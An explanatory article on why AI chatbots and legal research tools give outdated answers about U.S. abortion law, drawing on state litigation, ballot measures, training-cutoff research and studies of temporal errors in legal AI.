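# Outdated reproductive law in chatbot answers

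## How abortion law changes and how a chatbot learns it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about abortion law in the United States, but some of their answers describe law that has since changed. Most of it is state law, which voters, legislatures, judges and agencies can all change, sometimes within weeks of one another. The language model behind a chatbot learns from text collected up to a fixed date, so it can give a stale answer, which presents a lapsed rule as current. Someone who relies on that answer may travel for care that is legal in their own state, or miss a legal deadline.

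### What Dobbs did

From 1973, the U.S. Supreme Court read the federal Constitution as protecting abortion, and no state could ban it before viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb. The Court ended that rule on June 24, 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, a case about a Mississippi law against most abortions after 15 weeks. The Court upheld the law, overruled *Roe v. Wade* and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, and returned the regulation of abortion to "the people and their elected representatives".

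*Dobbs* allowed states to ban abortion, and several already had "trigger laws" written to take effect once *Roe* was overturned. These bans began at different times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *State Laws Restricting or Prohibiting Abortion* (2026), the Arkansas attorney general activated that state's ban on the day of the ruling by certifying the end of *Roe*. Mississippi's ban took effect ten days after a similar notice, and the bans in Idaho, Tennessee and Texas had a thirty-day delay.

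Since then, court fights over bans have depended on the wording of state constitutions, as the Associated Press' *Wyoming judge blocks law that bans all but earliest abortions* (2026) explains. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Reproductive Rights State Policy Snapshot* counts nearly 1,000 bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and over 300 enacted. The Center campaigns for abortion rights, and its count includes bills on fertility treatment and maternal health, so the number of new abortion laws is smaller.

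### State, week, reason, method and date

Whether abortion is legal in the United States depends on the state. The table gives the limits that the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, listed as in effect in November 2026.

| Limit | Where |
|---|---|
| Ban at all stages, with exceptions | 13 states: nine in the South (Alabama, Arkansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Oklahoma, Tennessee, Texas and West Virginia), plus Idaho, Indiana, North Dakota and South Dakota |
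| 6 weeks | Florida, Georgia, Iowa, South Carolina |
| 12 weeks | Nebraska, North Carolina |
| 18 weeks | Utah |
| Later limits, many of them at viability | 21 states |
| No limit | Alaska, Colorado, Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota, New Jersey, New Mexico, Oregon, Vermont, and Washington, D.C. |

Week limits need careful reading because states count from different starting points. Doctors usually count from the first day of the last menstrual period, but some statutes count from fertilization, about two weeks later (KFF, *Abortions Later in Pregnancy in a Post-Dobbs Era*, 2024). Ohio's "20 weeks" since fertilization is therefore about 22 weeks since the last menstrual period. Viability has no fixed week, though doctors and lawmakers often presume it begins at 24 weeks.

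A difference of a few weeks in the gestational limit affects many people. KFF, a health-policy research organization, reports in its *Abortion in the United States Dashboard* that 45% of abortions occur at six weeks or earlier, 36% at seven to nine weeks and 13% at ten to thirteen. A chatbot that gives a twelve-week limit where the limit is six misinforms people who are between those two points in pregnancy, when nearly half of abortions occur.

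The reason for an abortion can also make it lawful. KFF's *Policy Tracker* (2026) sorts the exceptions to state bans into four kinds: danger to the patient's life, danger to the patient's health, rape or incest, and a fatal fetal condition. Few states recognize all four. Idaho's statute makes exceptions for danger to the patient's life and, in the first trimester, for rape or incest. According to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Holds Idaho’s Near-Total Abortion Ban Unconstitutional* (2026), a federal judge barred Idaho on August 13, 2026, from enforcing its ban against abortions needed to protect the patient's health. The text of the statute did not change. Guttmacher's November table shows no health exception for Idaho, so it is unclear whether the judge's order still applied by then.

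A state may allow abortion and still restrict how a patient obtains it. As of December 1, 2025, 13 states let only physicians provide abortion pills, and five either required the prescriber to be physically present or prohibited telemedicine, according to KFF's *State Profiles for Women's Health*.

### The layers beneath one answer

Wyoming shows what the date adds, and how many kinds of law a single answer may have to combine.

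A state's constitution overrides its statutes. In 2012, amid conservative opposition to the Affordable Care Act, Wyoming voters approved a constitutional amendment protecting a competent adult's right to make health care decisions. The Wyoming Supreme Court struck down two abortion bans under that amendment on January 6, 2026. The legislature then passed a ban on abortion once doctors can detect cardiac activity, generally around six weeks. Fox News' *Wyoming court blocks fetal heartbeat abortion law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the ban on March 9, and it took effect that month.

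The new limit had been in force for about six weeks, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Casper Judge Blocks Wyoming's 'Heartbeat' Abortion Ban* (2026), when Judge Dan Forgey blocked it on April 24. The statute provided for a ban after viability if that happened, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the governor certified this fallback on May 1. Someone who asked a chatbot about the law in mid-April, in the last week of April and in mid-May should have received three different answers.

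In June a second Wyoming judge struck down three other abortion laws, all from 2025: one on ultrasounds and waiting periods, one on clinic standards and one on off-label prescribing. Wolfson (2026) reported on November 23, in *Wyoming AG asks high court to rebuff ruling on 3 abortion laws*, that the state had appealed and that abortion remained legal while the case continued.

Maintained sources now list different limits for Wyoming. Guttmacher lists viability, while KFF's dashboard, dated November 16, 2026, lists six weeks. The court order and the governor's certificate both support Guttmacher's listing. KFF's page also has a small counting error. It gives the number of states with limits at or near viability as 17 but names only 16, and its groups add up to 50 states only if the number is 16.

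Federal drug rules apply in addition to state abortion law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs for the whole country, and for mifepristone it has added a set of conditions, known as a REMS, on prescribing and dispensing. A state ban can forbid an abortion that meets all the federal conditions.

Even where abortion is legal, patients may not have access to an open clinic. Wyoming has one clinic that performs procedural abortions, in Casper. Fortune reported that in early 2025, while abortion remained legal, the clinic was not seeing patients as usual and some women had to leave the state, until a judge suspended two laws in April. Conversely, people can get abortion pills in states that ban abortion. Amy Merrill of Plan C, a group that directs people to the pills, told Salon in *AI’s abortion misinformation problem* that some AI tools take "abortion is banned in Texas" to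 mean that no form of abortion is available there, although people receive pills by mail. That availability does not settle whether the pills are legal, and in 2025 Texas enacted a law that lets private citizens sue those who mail or prescribe them.

Layers of law can also conflict for a while. Missouri voters added abortion rights to the state constitution in November 2024, but the amendment did not expressly undo the statutory ban, and the Southeast Missourian's *Missouri voters enshrine abortion rights* noted that supporters would have to sue. Litigation over the details continued, and a judge's final ruling reinstated access to medication abortion only in June 2026, according to KSHB's *Missourians reject Amendment 3 in Nov. 3 election* (2026).

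### Enacted, in effect, enjoined, stayed, struck down, repealed

Six terms describe where a law stands. Suppose that Franklin, an invented state, adopts a twelve-week limit.

| Date | What happens in Franklin | Status | Can the state enforce the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | The legislature passes the limit and the governor signs it, with a start date of July 1 | Enacted | No |
| July 1 | The start date arrives | In effect | Yes |
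| July 20 | A trial judge forbids enforcement while a lawsuit proceeds | Enjoined | No |
| August 5 | An appeals court suspends the judge's order | Injunction stayed | Yes |
| January 10 | The state supreme court rules that the limit violates the state constitution | Struck down | No |
| April 2 | The legislature deletes the limit from the code | Repealed | No |

For a patient fourteen weeks pregnant, the correct answer changes four times in thirteen months. The stay causes the most confusion. It suspends a court's ruling, and when that ruling is an injunction blocking a law, the law comes back into force. A headline that a court has "stayed" an abortion ruling may therefore mean a ban has returned.

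Franklin's printed code would show the limit until the repeal, including the months in which nobody could enforce it. The Congressional Research Service warns that real state codes may also keep laws after a court has enjoined them or found them unconstitutional. Its tables strike through laws that ended by repeal, constitutional amendment or a state supreme court ruling, but not laws that are enjoined. Utah's near-total ban appears there without a strikethrough, while Guttmacher gives the limit in effect as 18 weeks. Iowa's code had two overlapping six-week laws until 2026, when the legislature repealed the one that was enjoined. Wisconsin's supreme court held in July 2025 that the words of the state's old statute do "not ban abortion in the State of Wisconsin".

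Even after a measure passes, it may face a court challenge or not yet be in effect. Virginia voters approved an abortion-rights amendment on November 3, 2026, and EWTN News' *Abortion wins in 3 states amid major Democratic victories in US midterms* (2026) reported that legal actions still challenged its validity. Arizona repealed its pre-*Roe* ban in 2024, but the repeal did not take effect until September 14 of that year.

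### Mifepristone and misoprostol

Much of the recent dispute concerns two drugs. Mifepristone blocks progesterone, a hormone that a pregnancy needs to continue. Misoprostol makes the uterus contract and empty. In the FDA-approved regimen, which can be used up to ten weeks of pregnancy, a patient takes mifepristone first and misoprostol one to two days later. Misoprostol can also end a pregnancy on its own, and clinicians use it this way where they cannot obtain mifepristone.

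Mifepristone and misoprostol have uses besides abortion. Doctors give them together, or misoprostol alone, to complete a miscarriage. Mifepristone, under another brand name and at a higher daily dose, controls high blood sugar in some adults with Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder. The FDA originally approved misoprostol to prevent stomach ulcers in people who take certain painkillers. Obstetricians also use it to induce labor, soften the cervix before a procedure and treat heavy bleeding after birth.

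These uses make it harder to say what is "banned". A law against abortion may still allow the drugs to be prescribed for miscarriage, while a law restricting the drugs themselves may affect patients who are not pregnant. Louisiana, for example, has classified both drugs as controlled substances. A law may also affect abortion indirectly, as with Wyoming's 2025 law on off-label prescribing, which means prescribing a drug for a purpose outside its approved label. Wolfson reports that critics say the law would in effect ban common abortion medications, while the state's lawyers maintain that it places no restrictions on abortion providers. A chatbot asked whether abortion pills are legal in Wyoming would need to know about this law and the dispute over it.

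### How a chatbot comes by a legal fact

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books, news and other writing. Each prediction adjusts the model's numerical weights. What the model learns about abortion law in Texas or Wyoming is stored as patterns in those weights, without a list of statutes showing when each one last changed.

According to the developer, the training data contain nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. The developer then trains and tests the model further, so the public usually gets access months after the cutoff, and people may keep using the model for another year or more.

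A hypothetical model with a training cutoff of March 31, 2026, and a release that September would have data showing Wyoming's six-week law in effect. Judge Forgey blocked that law 24 days after the cutoff, more than four months before the model's release. An older model with a cutoff at the end of January would have data on the Wyoming supreme court's decision to strike down the earlier bans, but not on the six-week law. In late 2026, the older model's answers would happen to be more accurate.

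Training text can also be wrong when it is published. Salon's article, which warns about misinformation from chatbots and cites research from 2025, describes abortion in Missouri as highly restricted, with limited exceptions for medical emergencies. That description fits the old ban better than the state constitution, which has allowed abortion until viability since December 2024. A model trained on a wide range of text will learn from sentences like that one as well as from correct ones.

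A memory-only answer is one the model produces from its weights alone. With retrieval, the system sends a query to a search engine and gives the model text from the pages it finds to use in its answer. Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews routinely work from search results. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can also search the web, but in ordinary use the model often decides whether a question requires it. The word "today" or "latest" is an obvious cue to search, but a question such as "how many weeks do I have in Georgia?" may look like settled knowledge, and the model may answer it from memory. The model must answer from memory when a user or employer has switched search off, when another company has built an app on the model without connecting a search tool, or when someone runs a downloaded model offline. Two people who ask the same model the same question can therefore get answers that reflect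 the law at different dates.

### How many people ask

Salon reports an estimate that one in seven people have used AI for a health question instead of seeing a general practitioner. Salon doesn't give the survey, country or date behind the figure, so the figure is weak evidence of how common this is. The estimate also doesn't separate legal questions from questions about symptoms or treatment.

Salon found published data lacking for abortion in particular, and the nearest substitute is web traffic. Plan C has seen spikes in visitors from ChatGPT, and Rebecca Nall, founder of the abortion directory I Need an A, says that referrals from AI assistants have risen "pretty significantly" over two years. These counts exclude people who read an answer without clicking a link, who are the least likely to notice that the law had changed.

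## What makes an answer stale, and why models give stale answers

Being out of date is one of several ways a legal answer can be wrong. These errors have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

### A definition

Let L(j, q, t) stand for the correct answer to question q in jurisdiction j on date t. If j is Wyoming and q is "how far into pregnancy is abortion legal?", then L was six weeks on April 15, 2026, and viability on May 15. An answer that someone receives on date t is stale when two conditions hold:

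- It differs from L(j, q, t), so it is wrong on the day the user reads it.
- It equals L(j, q, t′) for some earlier date t′, so it was once right.

A chatbot that gave Wyoming's limit as six weeks in November 2026 would meet both conditions.

The table distinguishes stale answers from similar ones, using the invented state of Franklin. Franklin passed a twelve-week limit on abortion on March 3. The limit took effect on July 1, and the state supreme court struck it down the following January 10. Before the limit took effect and after the court struck it down, Franklin allowed abortion until viability.

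| Error | Date of the question | Answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale answer | February 1, after the ruling | "The limit is 12 weeks." | The court ended that limit on January 10 |
| Fabrication | February 1 | "Section 88-B requires an affidavit to the state treasurer." | No such section has existed in Franklin or anywhere else |
| Wrong state's law | February 1 | "The limit is six weeks." | That is the limit next door |
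| Incompleteness | February 1 | "Abortion is legal until viability." | True, but the user asked what she must do first, and Franklin has a 24-hour waiting period |
| Passed law treated as in force | April 10, before the start date | "The limit is 12 weeks." | The limit starts on July 1 |
| Recency bias | September 1, with the limit in effect | "An abortion at 14 weeks on June 15 was illegal." | The limit began after June 15, so the older rule governs |

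When a question concerns a past event, the date of that event is part of q. The correct answer to "was the June 15 abortion lawful?" is therefore yes on September 1, as it was in June. "No" was never correct, so it isn't a stale answer. A model that gives it shows recency bias, because it has applied the newest rule to something that happened before the rule existed.

Testers need to know the date of an answer to classify it. "The limit is 12 weeks" is stale in February and premature in April. Some wrong answers also fit two headings at once. Six weeks is an old limit for Wyoming and the current limit in Florida, Georgia, Iowa and South Carolina, so a tester who sees only "six weeks" in an answer about Wyoming cannot tell whether the model reproduced the state's old law or gave another state's limit.

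Taken literally, the definition is also too broad. If a state banned abortion before 1973 and has allowed it ever since, "Abortion is banned" would count as stale because it was once correct there, though the model has more likely mixed up two states. Recording how long ago an answer was last correct helps identify such cases. A gap of half a century would suggest a cause other than old training text, but for Wyoming's six-week limit in late November 2026 the gap is seven months, which makes old training text plausible.

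### North Dakota's ban, struck down and restored

In North Dakota an answer could become stale and later become correct again, with no change in the model.

North Dakota enacted a trigger ban in 2007, and a clinic sued over it, as the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Challenging North Dakota’s Abortion Bans* recounts. A court blocked enforcement while the case continued. On March 16, 2023, the state supreme court left that injunction in place and held that the state constitution protects abortions needed to preserve a woman's life or health, according to the ABA Journal's *North Dakota Constitution protects abortions needed to protect women's life and health*. That year, lawmakers replaced the trigger ban with an amended ban that allows abortion after rape or incest only in the first six weeks.

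In September 2024, Judge Bruce Romanick struck down North Dakota's amended abortion ban. ABC News' *North Dakota judge strikes down the state's abortion ban* quotes his finding that women in the state have "a fundamental right to choose abortion before viability". The state appealed and asked for a stay, but Romanick refused, according to ABC News' *North Dakota's abortion ban will remain on hold during court appeal*. The state supreme court also refused, the Kiowa County Press reported in *North Dakota Supreme Court denies state's request to reinstate abortion ban*. The court's opinion is dated January 24, 2025.

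The same court restored the ban on November 21, 2025. Three of its five justices agreed with the lower court that the law was unconstitutionally vague, but the state constitution requires four votes to strike down a statute (Religion Clause, *North Dakota Supreme Court Upholds State's Abortion Ban*, 2025). According to the official notice, the separate opinions had the effect of reversing Romanick's judgment (North Dakota Courts, *New Opinion*, 2025). Performing an abortion is again a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, though the law protects patients from prosecution (PBS, *Abortion banned again in North Dakota*). Guttmacher's table for November 2026 lists the ban as in effect.

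Suppose two models answer from memory. One has training data up to June 2024 and answers that North Dakota bans abortion. The other has data up to June 2025 and answers that abortion is legal there before viability. In October 2025, the older model's answer was stale and the newer model's was correct. By December 2025, the older model's answer was correct again and the newer model's was stale.

Under the definition, the older model's answer in December 2025 is correct, although only by accident. A test of whether a model is up to date should therefore use questions whose answers changed after the model's cutoff and did not change back. It should also check each claim separately, because a model might correctly say that North Dakota bans abortion but cite the 2007 trigger law, which lawmakers have since replaced.

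The vote could also lead a model with the November ruling in its training data to answer that the ban had fallen, because a majority of the justices found it unconstitutional. That answer was true until the day of the ruling, so it counts as stale, even though the model had new information and misread it. The definition covers only the answer, so the cause has to be investigated separately.

### Casey's standard after Dobbs

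A system with access to current documents can also give a stale answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. The tools retrieve text from the companies' own databases of cases or articles.

In an early draft, Magesh and colleagues report asking Lexis+ AI what standard of review applies to abortion regulations under the U.S. Constitution. The tool answered that "currently" the governing standard was the "undue burden" test from *Casey*, which made a regulation unconstitutional if it put a substantial obstacle in the path of a woman seeking an abortion before viability. *Dobbs* overruled *Casey* in June 2022. The correct answer was rational-basis review, a much more lenient test under which courts generally uphold a law rationally linked to a legitimate purpose. LexisNexis launched the tool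 in October 2023, so the answer was at least 15 months out of date.

This example fits the definition because the question named the federal Constitution, which made the jurisdiction clear, and the answer had been correct until *Dobbs*.

The tool cited a real case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned and which LexisNexis's citation-checking system marked with a positive symbol. But *Reynolds* describes the *Casey* test, and the tool repeated that description as current law. The symbol applied only to *Reynolds* itself, not to every older rule the opinion discusses. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed and was still good law would have missed the error.

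Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, made the same mistake about the undue burden standard. The correct law was in the three articles it cited, all of which discuss the reversal of *Roe* and *Casey*. One mentions the overturning of *Roe* in its title.

The study doesn't give a rate of stale answers. Magesh and colleagues ran the Lexis+ AI question as a trial before they built their set of 202 test questions, so it is not part of their results. They call an answer a "hallucination" if it is incorrect or cites a source that does not support it. They counted "inapplicable authority" as a contributing cause in 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 34% of Practical Law's and 23% of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, but that category combines overruled cases with cases from the wrong court or jurisdiction.

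The tools have also changed since Magesh and colleagues tested them in spring 2024 (the peer-reviewed version came out in 2025). LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with a newer Westlaw tool, though it doesn't say whether any involved outdated law.

### Old text outnumbers new text

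Judges, lawyers, journalists and campaigners wrote about abortion under *Roe* for 49 years, but they have had a little over four years to write about the law since *Dobbs*. A model learns from how often patterns occur, so the larger body of old text can outweigh the new text even when the training data contain both.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found this imbalance in the training sets of several open models. One set, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the whole set were versions from before 2023.

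Cheng and colleagues identified two reasons. First, much of the training text came from Common Crawl, an archive of repeated snapshots of the web, and a 2023 snapshot contained many versions of Wikipedia pages from as far back as 2016, some of them copies on other websites. Second, the software meant to remove duplicates missed many of them, including pages that differed only in their spacing.

A comparison of two versions of the Pythia model family supports the view that quantity matters. The standard version was trained on data that deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and its predictions matched text from that month best. After the developers removed the duplicates from the training data, the model's predictions best matched text from an earlier date.

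A similar imbalance is likely for abortion law, which Cheng and colleagues did not examine, because law firms, clinics and news sites leave old explanations online and other sites copy them.

LLMpedia's *Abortion in the United States*, an encyclopedia article that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote from memory, does not mention *Dobbs*. It names *Roe* and *Casey* as landmark cases and says that referendums in Kentucky and Michigan were decisive, which probably refers to the votes both states held in November 2022, after *Dobbs*. If so, the model had learned about later events but still left out the ruling that prompted them. The article never claims that *Roe* is still in force, so by the definition above it is incomplete rather than stale. A single article also cannot show how often models make this omission.

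### The effective cutoff

Because of this imbalance, a model's effective cutoff on a subject can be earlier than the training cutoff its developer states. Cheng and colleagues measured the difference with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023, and took the month whose versions a model predicted best as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

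Models trained on the data set with three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia had an effective cutoff of March 2020. For RedPajama, the effective cutoff was in 2019, about four years before the newest Wikipedia text in the data. The effective cutoff can also vary by subject. Cheng and colleagues found that effective cutoffs for *New York Times* articles matched the stated dates in the models they could test.

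Those models are now several generations old, and the method requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which most companies don't provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a method that works on any chatbot. They had a language model draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on a certain day. They scored each model's answers from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find the dates at which its scores dropped sharply.

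| Model | Stated cutoff | Sharp drops in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2024 and early 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

The stated cutoff was roughly right for Grok-4 and about ten months too late for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell in stages, from 1.25 for events before February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. The model therefore answered less reliably about events in the almost two years before its stated cutoff than about older ones. Some of that drop may be due to the model declining to answer more often, since it declined 47% of the questions from the middle period and 29% of the earlier ones.

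### No clock and no warning flags

A model's weights do not update as time passes. The company that runs a chatbot can include the current date in the model's instructions, but the date alone does not show which laws have changed.

Models also estimate their own knowledge cutoffs poorly. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it gave November 2023, about a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the drop in its scores. If a model's estimate of its cutoff is wrong, it cannot reliably identify which of its answers may be out of date.

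Models sometimes decline to answer questions about events after their cutoff, but this protection may be weaker for law. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the news questions from after its last drop, and GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%. A model trained before a shooting has no answer to recall when asked who the victim was. But a question about a state's abortion limit has an answer on every date, so a model asked about Wyoming can recall an old limit that was once accurate, and nothing in the question shows that the limit has changed.

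Pęzik and colleagues describe a similar case from workplace safety. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed intervention. The model relied on U.S. standards and did not mention a stricter European Union limit from February 2024, after the model's probable training cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues call the U.S. standards outdated, but the EU limit does not apply to American factories, so whether the answer was stale depends on where the workers were.

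Legal databases attach warnings to cases that later courts have overruled, but a language model's weights have no equivalent. Training on an article about *Dobbs* does not find and correct what the model learned from thousands of articles about *Casey*. Old articles also describe the law of their time as "current", and the model learns that wording along with the rule.

Even when a database flags an overruled case, the warning can fail to reach the user. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the system suppressed citations to flagged cases but kept the text that relied on them. If so, the system removed the citation that would have helped a lawyer catch the error.

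### The chance that the law has changed

A simple model shows how the risk grows with time. Suppose a state's law on some question changes at an average rate of λ times a year, and that g years separate the model's effective cutoff from the day of the question. Divide the gap into n short slices. The chance of no change in one slice is about 1 − λg/n, and the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − λg/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λg). The chance of at least one change is therefore:

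1 − e^(−λg)

With one change every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and a gap of eighteen months (g = 1.5), the chance of at least one change during the gap is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%. A gap this long is ordinary. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, had a stated cutoff of January 2025, so anyone who used it without search in July 2026 faced a gap of eighteen months.

| Average rate of change | Gap of 6 months | Gap of 18 months | Gap of 3 years |
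|---|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years (λ = 0.1) | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| Once in two years (λ = 0.5) | 22% | 53% | 78% |
| Twice a year (λ = 2) | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |

These rates are illustrative, not estimates for real states. Wyoming's limit changed at least twice between March and May 2026, a faster pace than any in the table. The formula assumes that changes occur independently and at a steady rate, but real changes cluster, because one ruling can lead to an appeal, a stay and a new statute within months. Ballot measures also take effect on dates known in advance.

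The gap is longer when a model's effective cutoff is earlier than its stated one. Pęzik and colleagues found a ten-month difference for GPT-OSS-120B, which would extend a gap of 1.5 years to 2.33 years. At λ = 0.5, this would raise the chance of a change from 53% to 69%.

Answers that depend on several rules are more likely to be stale. If a question covers the week limit, the exceptions and the rules on pills, and each changes independently once every two years on average, the combined rate is λ = 1.5 changes per year. The chance that at least one rule has changed within eighteen months is then about 89%.

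A change in the law does not always make the old answer wrong, as North Dakota showed. If a state can only switch between "banned" and "legal", two switches bring it back to where it started, so a remembered answer is wrong only after an odd number of switches. The chance of that is:

(1 − e^(−2λg)) / 2

With λ = 0.5 and g = 1.5, this gives about 39%. The other 14 percentage points of the original 53% are cases in which the law changed and then changed back, so the old answer is right by accident.

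### The opposite error in Chinese civil cases

The causes described so far lead models to give an old rule where a new one applies. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found models giving a new rule where an old one applies.

China's Civil Code took effect on January 1, 2021, and replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage, inheritance and other subjects. A court hearing a dispute today may still have to apply the old statutes, because which law applies generally depends on when the relevant events happened. If someone guaranteed a debt in 2016 and the case reached court in 2023, the older law may govern. The Code can still apply to earlier events in some cases, for instance where it fills a gap in the old law or better protects the parties' rights.

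Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half applying the old statutes and half the Code. They gave each model the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and asked which legal provisions applied. The models had no retrieval, so they answered from memory.

The score is the number of provisions that the model identified in the correct version, divided by the number that appear on either the model's list or the court's. Suppose the court applied two old provisions, and the model named one of them correctly, gave the new version of the other, and added an irrelevant third. The model would score one out of three. To limit costs, Huang and colleagues tested samples of 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases, repeated four times, instead of every judgment.

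All nine models scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. The last column gives the old-law scores after a short reminder to consider when events happened and whether the law applies retroactively.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 24% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 14% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 1% | 11% |
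| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75% | 9% | 39% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% | 8% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 15% | 33% |
| Qwen3-80B | 80% | 3% | 39% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77% | 2% | 35% |
| LegalOne-8B | 80% | 9% | 28% |

Citing the Code where an old statute governed accounted for between 69% and 94% of each model's errors, weighted by the number of laws a case required. The opposite mistake, citing an old statute where the Code governed, accounted for at most 14%.

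Ignorance of the old law does not explain this well. In a separate quiz of 50 questions, the models scored between 88% and 100% at identifying whether a given provision came from the Code or an earlier statute. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about when each version applies. But they often failed to apply this knowledge to the facts of a case.

Stronger general reasoning did not reliably help either. Without a reminder, the models' scores on three reasoning tests correlated only weakly with their old-law scores (0.15 to 0.19). With the short reminder, the correlations rose to between 0.47 and 0.70. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models default to the newer law and that a reminder prompts them to reconsider. In four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could examine, the reminder also made the models less certain when reasoning about which version applied.

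A longer hint, which summarized the rules on retroactivity and its exceptions, raised Qwen3-80B to 51% but Claude Opus 4.6 to only 16%. Huang and colleagues tried the hints only on old-law cases, so the results do not show whether a reminder about timing would also push a model towards old law where the Code governs.

Newer models do better, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 still scored higher on new-law cases than on old-law cases in every setting. On old-law cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 12% and 41%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 28% and 32%.

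Models favour the new law in China and the old law on abortion, possibly because they follow whichever rule their training text most often presents as current, without checking it against the date in the question. The Code had been in force for years before these models appeared, so their training data probably contained plenty of text that treated it as current. A recent change to a state's abortion law may appear in only a few documents, or come after the training cutoff. The study did not test this explanation, and Huang and colleagues warn that results from Chinese civil cases may not carry over to other legal systems.

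Their findings do count against a tempting remedy, which is to tell the system to prefer the newest text. That would help with *Casey*, but it would fail in other situations that arise in abortion law:

- A doctor who asks whether an abortion she performed last year was legal needs the law of last year.
- Arizona's repeal of its old ban was the newest statute for months before it took effect on September 14, 2024.
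- Wyoming's six-week law was newer than the rule it displaced, and it was unenforceable from April 24, 2026.

In each case, the system would have to establish the as-of date and then find the rule in effect on that date.

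## State ballot measures of 2024 and what followed

Voters in ten states decided eleven abortion measures on November 5, 2024. Measures protecting abortion rights passed in seven states and failed in three, according to KFF's *The Status of Abortion-related State Ballot Initiatives Since Dobbs*. But the limit on how far into pregnancy abortion is legal changed in only two of the ten states, Arizona and Missouri, and neither change took effect on election day.

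The table gives each measure's result, the date it took effect and the state's limit in November 2026, leaving out exceptions.

| State and measure | Proposal | Yes vote | In effect | Limit in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Proposition 139 | Right to abortion until viability | 62% | November 25, 2024 | Viability |
| Colorado, Amendment 79 | Right to abortion, and an end to the ban on public funding | 62% | December 2024 | None |
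| Florida, Amendment 4 | Right to abortion until viability | 57% (60% needed) | Failed | 6 weeks |
| Maryland, Question 1 | Right to reproductive freedom | 76% | On the governor's proclamation after the count | None |
| Missouri, Amendment 3 | Right to abortion until viability | 52% | December 5, 2024 | Viability |
| Montana, CI-128 | Right to abortion until viability | 58% | July 1, 2025 | Viability |
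| Nebraska, Initiative 434 | Ban after the first trimester | 55% | December 2024 | 12 weeks |
| Nebraska, Initiative 439 | Right to abortion until viability | 49% | Failed | 12 weeks |
| Nevada, Question 6 | Right to abortion until viability | 64% | Not before a second vote in 2026 | 24 weeks |
| New York, Proposal 1 | Ban on discrimination over pregnancy and reproductive health care | 62% | January 1, 2025 | 24 weeks |
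| South Dakota, Amendment G | Right to abortion, with more state control in each trimester | 41% | Failed | Ban at all stages |

The 2024 amendments in Colorado, Maryland, Montana and New York did not change how late in pregnancy abortion is allowed. They protect the existing rules from future legislatures. A model with no training data on these four votes would still give the right limit.

A chatbot could also get other questions wrong. Colorado's amendment removed a 1984 ban on public funding for abortion but did not itself pay for anyone's care. In 2025, the legislature passed a law extending Medicaid coverage to abortion from January 2026. The answer to "will Medicaid pay for my abortion in Colorado?" therefore changed about fourteen months after voters approved the amendment.

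### Majorities that left the law alone

Florida's measure failed with a larger share of the vote than Missouri's, which passed, because Florida requires 60% for a constitutional amendment and Missouri requires only a majority. Florida's six-week limit, which took effect on May 1, 2024, therefore stayed in force. A chatbot answer based on the fact that most Florida voters supported a right to abortion until viability will give the wrong limit.

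Nebraska voters faced two conflicting measures. The legislature had set a 12-week limit in 2023. Initiative 439, which failed, would have moved the limit to viability. Initiative 434, which passed, wrote a ban on abortion after the first trimester into the constitution, with exceptions for medical emergencies, rape and incest. If both had passed, the one with more yes votes would have prevailed wherever they conflicted.

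The Nation (2024) reported that organizers thought Nebraska's two abortion measures confused voters. The outcome could also lead a model to answer incorrectly, because Nebraska, Arizona and Missouri all approved abortion amendments in 2024, but Nebraska's restricts abortion. The amendment didn't change the state's 12-week limit or create a right to abortion before 12 weeks, so lawmakers may still set an earlier limit.

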